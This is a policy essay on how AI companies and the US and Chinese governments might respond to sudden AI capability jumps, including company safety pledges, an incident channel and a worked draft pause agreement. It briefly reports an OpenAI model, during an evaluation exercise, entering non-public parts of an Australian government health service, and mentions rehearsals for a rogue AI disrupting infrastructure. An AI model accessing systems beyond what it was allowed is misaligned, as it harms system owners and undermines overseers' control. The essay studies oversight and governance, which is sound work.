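These pauses suggest that companies will stop for reasons other than a threshold, sometimes on a larger scale. Responding to a break-in doesn't require agreement on whether a score of 1.9 is close enough to a threshold of 2. But an incident can only trigger a response after something has gone wrong, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, so its rivals can't safely plan their own restraint around the pause.

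After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also adopted a much narrower if-then rule. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule may prove more useful than another broad threshold because it has a clear deadline and a cautious default, which the company's broader promises lack. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

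### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies and governments on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also supported the essay. Critics worried that tighter rules would protect established companies from competition.

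METR's assessment of how much Anthropic's research had sped up is the most visible result so far, but METR had no power to stop anything. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions, but neither body is an independent evaluator.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes the accord as a promise to "self-police" that the White House preferred to regulation. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee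 the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

As reported, the accord includes no capability threshold and no agreed response to a sudden jump in capability, so a company could comply with all of it during an intelligence explosion without slowing down.

The companies seem to expect emergencies. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been privately rehearsing what they would do if a rogue AI disrupted banks, power or the internet, including how they would explain it to Congress. These rehearsals are sensible, but while the plans stay private, companies can't use them to learn how the others would respond.

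On 30 November both companies asked for common rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company will accept if its competitors must too.

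OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor their models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Common standards would spread that burden across the industry, but InfoCom points out that OpenAI left open who would enforce them.

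### Learning or giving way

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's February revision at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could otherwise have kept its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in the policy and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could be so expensive.

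In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund share part of this concern, since other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic rewrote its policy just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached one threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI revising its framework as its models approached critical levels. This timing fits both interpretations, because companies learn most about a threshold when they get close to it, which is also when their promise starts to restrict them.

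Anthropic kept the safeguards it could manage, and OpenAI accepted a few weeks' delay to Astra. Anthropic gave up the promise that might have made it lose its place among the leading companies. Some of its changes were real improvements, such as regular reports that also cover risky models used only inside the company. But learning alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the most burdensome promise. Anthropic more or less says so, since much of what it claims to have learned is that pausing alone would put it too far behind.

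Better information could solve this only if a company gains more by pausing with its rival than by carrying on while the rival pauses. Suppose two companies would each gain 5 units by pausing together, while one that paused alone would lose 10. If a company that carries on gains nothing whatever its rival does, each should pause once it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Evaluators inside both companies could provide that assurance. But if carrying on while the rival pauses brings 8 units, each company does better by carrying on, however much it trusts the other. A joint pause would then hold only if the penalty for breaking it were more than 3 units.

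Anthropic's policy, which promises to match careful competitors, makes most sense in the first situation. Amodei's appeal for a law suggests that he fears the second. Governments have so far acted mainly by requiring openness. California and the EU now expect developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate framework to show how its practices fit these requirements. Publication makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed, but companies can still drop one publicly, as Anthropic did.

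Companies could at least make their pledges slower to undo. Anthropic's policy allows a new version to take effect the day the company publishes it, whereas the US and the Soviet Union had to give six months' notice before leaving START. If Anthropic had promised the same notice before weakening its policy, the old terms would have lasted until late August 2026, and the company would have had to judge Claude Opus 5 by them.

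## US-China arrangements for sudden AI advances, with a worked draft

Only governments could arrange for Chinese companies to wait; six months' notice from Anthropic would not have made any of them do so. In 2026 the US and China began talking officially about AI again, more than two years after their last official dialogue, held in May 2024 under President Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

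### What the two governments have announced

After Xi visited Washington in late September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. They published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
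| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing for now. But most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. A later American government could argue that the channel covers only those systems, while China could cite its own text and expect a call about any AI.

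The two leaders also described their aims differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

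Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the dialogue in the talks before the summit, set out his expectations for it in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in charge, and said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary had not listed these subjects. A week after the speech, neither government had announced a date for the dialogue.

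Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. On AI, it reports only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding. In a CNBC interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. These promises differ, since a drone that picked its own target in a small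 skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the last.

The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 understanding covered far fewer decisions, but both governments included it in their published accounts.

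Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approved a hundred recommendations an hour would satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, but would hardly be making the decisions.

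Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) described American officials cutting back the G20's own agenda. But the presidents also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, so they may not have much time for AI.

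### What nobody has made public

The governments have not said who will staff the incident channel, which incidents call for an alert, or what should happen after one. The day after the announcement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes identified all three gaps and cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

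In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two outside experts suggest thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

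Triolo's and Chan's triggers would apply differently to an incident from June 2026. During a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to alert Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have.

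A capability jump might not count as an incident under either definition, because a company could double the speed of its research without breaking into anything or shutting down a hospital. Unless the governments also adopt guidelines for rapid capability growth, like those IFP recommended, the US could pull far ahead without having a reason to use the channel.

Triolo also notes that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. It would then need people who could understand the reports and had the authority to act on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority, and those with authority often can't evaluate an advanced model. An alert could therefore reach officials who didn't understand it, or be held up with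 experts who couldn't act on it.

Military talks between the US and China suggest that the details of an AI arrangement may take a long time to settle, especially since AI incidents are much harder to define than ships and aircraft. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters met in Shanghai later that month. The two armed forces were also still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

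Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The two governments could develop one by sending each other practice alerts every month, including some about capability jumps, and comparing what each thought the messages meant.

### Proposals for a fuller agreement

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice called for emergency preparedness agreements between states, which would go much further than a phone line. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires. The authorities would then know which models existed and what to watch for, information the incident channel lacks. States would still have to agree on where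 to put the tripwires and what to do when a model crossed one.

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper urging contingency plans. Support from people inside the AI companies is useful because those companies know most about whether a planned response is feasible and would have to carry out most of it.

A May 2026 RAND paper considers what the US could do while relations with China remain poor. According to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the paper's premise is that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests, and it proposes five lines of effort for preserving that option. Chatham House, a London think tank, has also looked at how to prepare for coordination after a crisis.

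Preparing now to cooperate after a crisis makes sense because a serious accident might change leaders' minds within days, while a workable text takes months to write. A government could draft terms and train inspectors now without asking its rival for anything. But a capability jump may not frighten anyone until one side is already too strong to want an agreement, so this approach works better for accidents that hurt both sides than for a lead that benefits one of them.

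Governments also have to decide what they can safely share. The 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that the main dangers of joint research are that it can advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. The paper considers shared protocols and ways to verify compliance among the more suitable areas for cooperation. An agreement on a sudden jump in capability would also need these most.

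Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of how well an AI system helps with hacking could also be used to train it to hack. If American officials gave Chinese inspectors their best test for a dangerous jump in ability, that test might help someone train a system that makes the jump.

### The case against an agreement

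Trump objects to more than sharing tests. In Shenzhen, he said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it almost completely good but accepted that it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's appeal for human control.

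A contingency agreement partly avoids this objection, because companies could carry on as before unless the trigger was met. But once it was met, the agreement would stop them from training larger models, which Trump would presumably regard as control. He would also give up progress when the US might have most to gain from it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a pause meant to allow time for defence could weaken it.

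Beijing has reasons to avoid a pause in AI development, and Xi's call for human control does not imply one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up. A country in that position would see a freeze as a way to keep it in second place. McGuire thinks the September announcements may already be close to the most the relationship can support, although dialogue could still build some confidence.

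Many Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported claims in Chinese state media that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. The commentators expected tighter American controls whatever happened in the talks.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

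Washington can want both an AI hotline and a lead in chips, so the timing doesn't prove that the US was negotiating in bad faith. But it would be hard to persuade Beijing that a temporary limit on training was unrelated to the permanent limits on its chips. A sensible agreement would therefore keep the two separate and bar either side from tightening its export controls because the trigger had been met.

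Trump offered Xi a different kind of assurance in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times, he said they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and even if both men mean it, their friendship gives their successors no agreement to follow.

### An illustrative draft

The following draft is deliberately modest. It lasts only a year, and it doesn't divide the gains from AI or require anyone to give up a model.

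| Part | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Parties | The US and Chinese governments, each responsible for developers based in its country, including their work on computers abroad |
| Trigger | A joint panel confirms within 72 hours that a developer has crossed two of three indicators |
| Promised response | A government that learns of a crossed indicator tells the other within 24 hours. If the panel confirms the trigger, developers in both countries train no model larger than the largest already finished, for 30 days |
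| Secrecy | The governments keep the text secret |
| What makes it hold | Either government may suspend trade concessions if the other breaks its promise |
| Expiry | One year after signing |

The three indicators are that a developer's pace of research has doubled since the year before signing, that private test scores have risen in three months by as much as they usually rise in a year, and that AI systems do more than half of a developer's research with only high-level supervision. In August, Anthropic put the share of its research done this way at 26%. "Size" means the computing power used for training.

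**Parties.** Washington could not yet promise that American companies would stop. The White House accord is voluntary, so the government would first need a law or contracts with the companies. Beijing might find it easier to order its companies to stop, but it would still need them to report their results honestly. The draft does not cover developers in other countries, so it would do nothing if one of them made the sudden advance.

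**Trigger.** With the test accuracy assumed earlier, requiring positive results on two of three tests would catch 97% of real jumps in capability. It would raise about 7 false alarms in 1,000 checks, compared with 50 for a single test, and 58% of its alarms would be real.

This again assumes unrelated errors, but two of the indicators depend on a company's internal records. A company that hid those records could prevent the panel from confirming the trigger, so the draft should count a refusal to open them as a crossed indicator.

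The 72-hour deadline is also unrealistic for a panel that starts from nothing. METR needed about eleven weeks of access to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up. To meet the deadline, inspectors would have to work at the leading companies all year and update their estimates every month, so that the panel only had to check the latest figures. If the panel still missed the deadline, a seven-day version of the limit could apply while it finished.

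The panel would need to protect its private tests as well. Each government could write half of the tasks, and developers would be scored only on the rival government's half. That would stop a government from coaching its own companies. The inspectors would run the tests on sealed computers and replace each task after use, because a developer might otherwise learn from it.

**Promised response.** A common ceiling affects the two countries differently. If the largest finished model is American, a Chinese company could keep training until its own model was as large. That makes the draft more attractive to Beijing and less so to Washington. A separate ceiling for each country would preserve the American lead, but Beijing would probably refuse it.

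The limit covers training runs already under way as well as new ones, so a company could not avoid it by starting early. But developers could still use their existing AI systems for research. If research was moving at twice its usual pace, they could make up to two months' worth of normal progress in the 30 days. The limit would therefore delay the next larger model but would not stop an intelligence explosion that came from better software. Its main value is to give the governments a month to negotiate. These talks would be much like MacAskill's convention, but with fewer countries and a smaller agenda.

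Each country could enforce the arrangement by withholding goods from the other. The US licenses some advanced chips for sale to China, and China supplies minerals that American industry needs. But both penalties are weaker than they look. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, so losing them might not hurt much. China was already considering countermeasures over the November chip rules, and a government that has used a penalty in an ordinary trade dispute can't threaten to use it again over a secret training run.

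Trade penalties might be enough to enforce a one-month limit, since neither country loses much by waiting. They would be far too weak if one more training run could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

**Expiry.** A one-year term limits the damage from a bad agreement and ends while Trump is still in office. But a company that expected to cross an indicator in the last month might delay reporting it until the agreement expired. The draft should say that any limit in force when the agreement expires still runs for its full 30 days. The governments should also decide whether to renew at least three months before the agreement expires.

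### The break-even test for the draft

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a capability jump during the year. It would do 100 units of harm without an agreement and 60 with one. A secret agreement has a 50% chance of leaking, because companies, inspectors and legislators would all have to know about it, and a leak would itself do 4 units of harm. The earlier formula gives

(0.2 × (100 − 60) − 0.5 × 4) / 60 = 0.10

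The draft is therefore worth signing only if it raises the chance of a jump by less than 10 percentage points.

Companies might rush some research before the trigger. Suppose this adds 4 percentage points, and a leak, which has a 50% chance of happening, would add another 8 by alarming companies that had not known about the limit. The expected rise is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08, which is just within the limit. Expected harm falls from 20 units to 18.8. That is a small gain for so much diplomatic work, and a modest change in the assumptions could remove it.

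| Change to the example | Largest rise the governments could tolerate |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| A 10% chance of a jump | 3.3 points |
| A 40% chance of a jump | 23.3 points |
| Harm falls only to 80 | 2.5 points |
| Harm falls only to 90 | None |
| No secret to leak | 13.3 points |

The benefit of the response is one of the most important assumptions. If a month without larger models prevented only 10 units of harm, the risk of a leak would cancel that benefit. Negotiators should therefore worry more about what the governments would do with the 30 days than about whether the panel had 48 or 72 hours.

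Publishing the draft would remove the risk of a leak, but more companies would know what to rush for. Suppose that raised the chance of a jump by 6 percentage points. If publication did no diplomatic harm, expected harm would be 15.6 units, lower than under secrecy. If it did the full 4 units of diplomatic harm, the total would be 19.6, slightly higher than under secrecy. Publication looks like the better choice because much of the anger over a leak comes from the concealment, which publication would avoid.

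### What could stay secret and what would go unseen

Full secrecy would be impractical anyway. Companies would have to know about a limit to obey it, and their investors and staff would notice if the largest training runs in both countries stopped in the same week. American law would require the government to tell Congress about a binding agreement, even a classified one.

The governments should publish the ceiling, the 30-day limit, the expiry date and the rule for a missed deadline. They could keep secret the test tasks, the companies' research records and the security arrangements for the alert channel. They could also keep the exact test threshold secret, which would make it harder for a company to stop just below it. But both governments and the panel would have to know the threshold, or they would argue about it later.

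Other countries should at least know that the limit is temporary and applies to both sides. If American and Chinese companies stopped together without explanation, other countries might suspect that the two powers had agreed to divide the technology between them.

Several breaches would be hard to see even with inspectors in the main data centres.

| Promise | Breach that the other side might miss | Possible remedy |
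|---|---|---|
| To give notice within 24 hours | Officials claim they learned of the result later than they did | Companies send dated reports to both governments' inspectors |
| To show the panel honest results | A company keeps its best model away from the tests | Inspectors compare the models tested with records of computing use |
| To train no larger model | A company splits the work between sites or rents chips in a third country | Data centres abroad report large customers |
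| To use the month for negotiation | A government stalls while its companies improve existing models | Either side can refuse to renew the agreement |

The November chip rules show that Washington already worries about what Chinese companies do on rented computers abroad. Beijing could have the same worry about American companies, which have much more computing power to move around. Persuading the countries that host those data centres to report on both American and Chinese companies would probably take longer than negotiating the rest of the draft.

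If Trump and Xi wanted to adopt only part of the draft in Doral, the 24-hour notice would be the easiest part. It would extend the incident channel to capability jumps without requiring anyone to slow down. But each government would have to learn of a jump from its own companies before it could warn the other.
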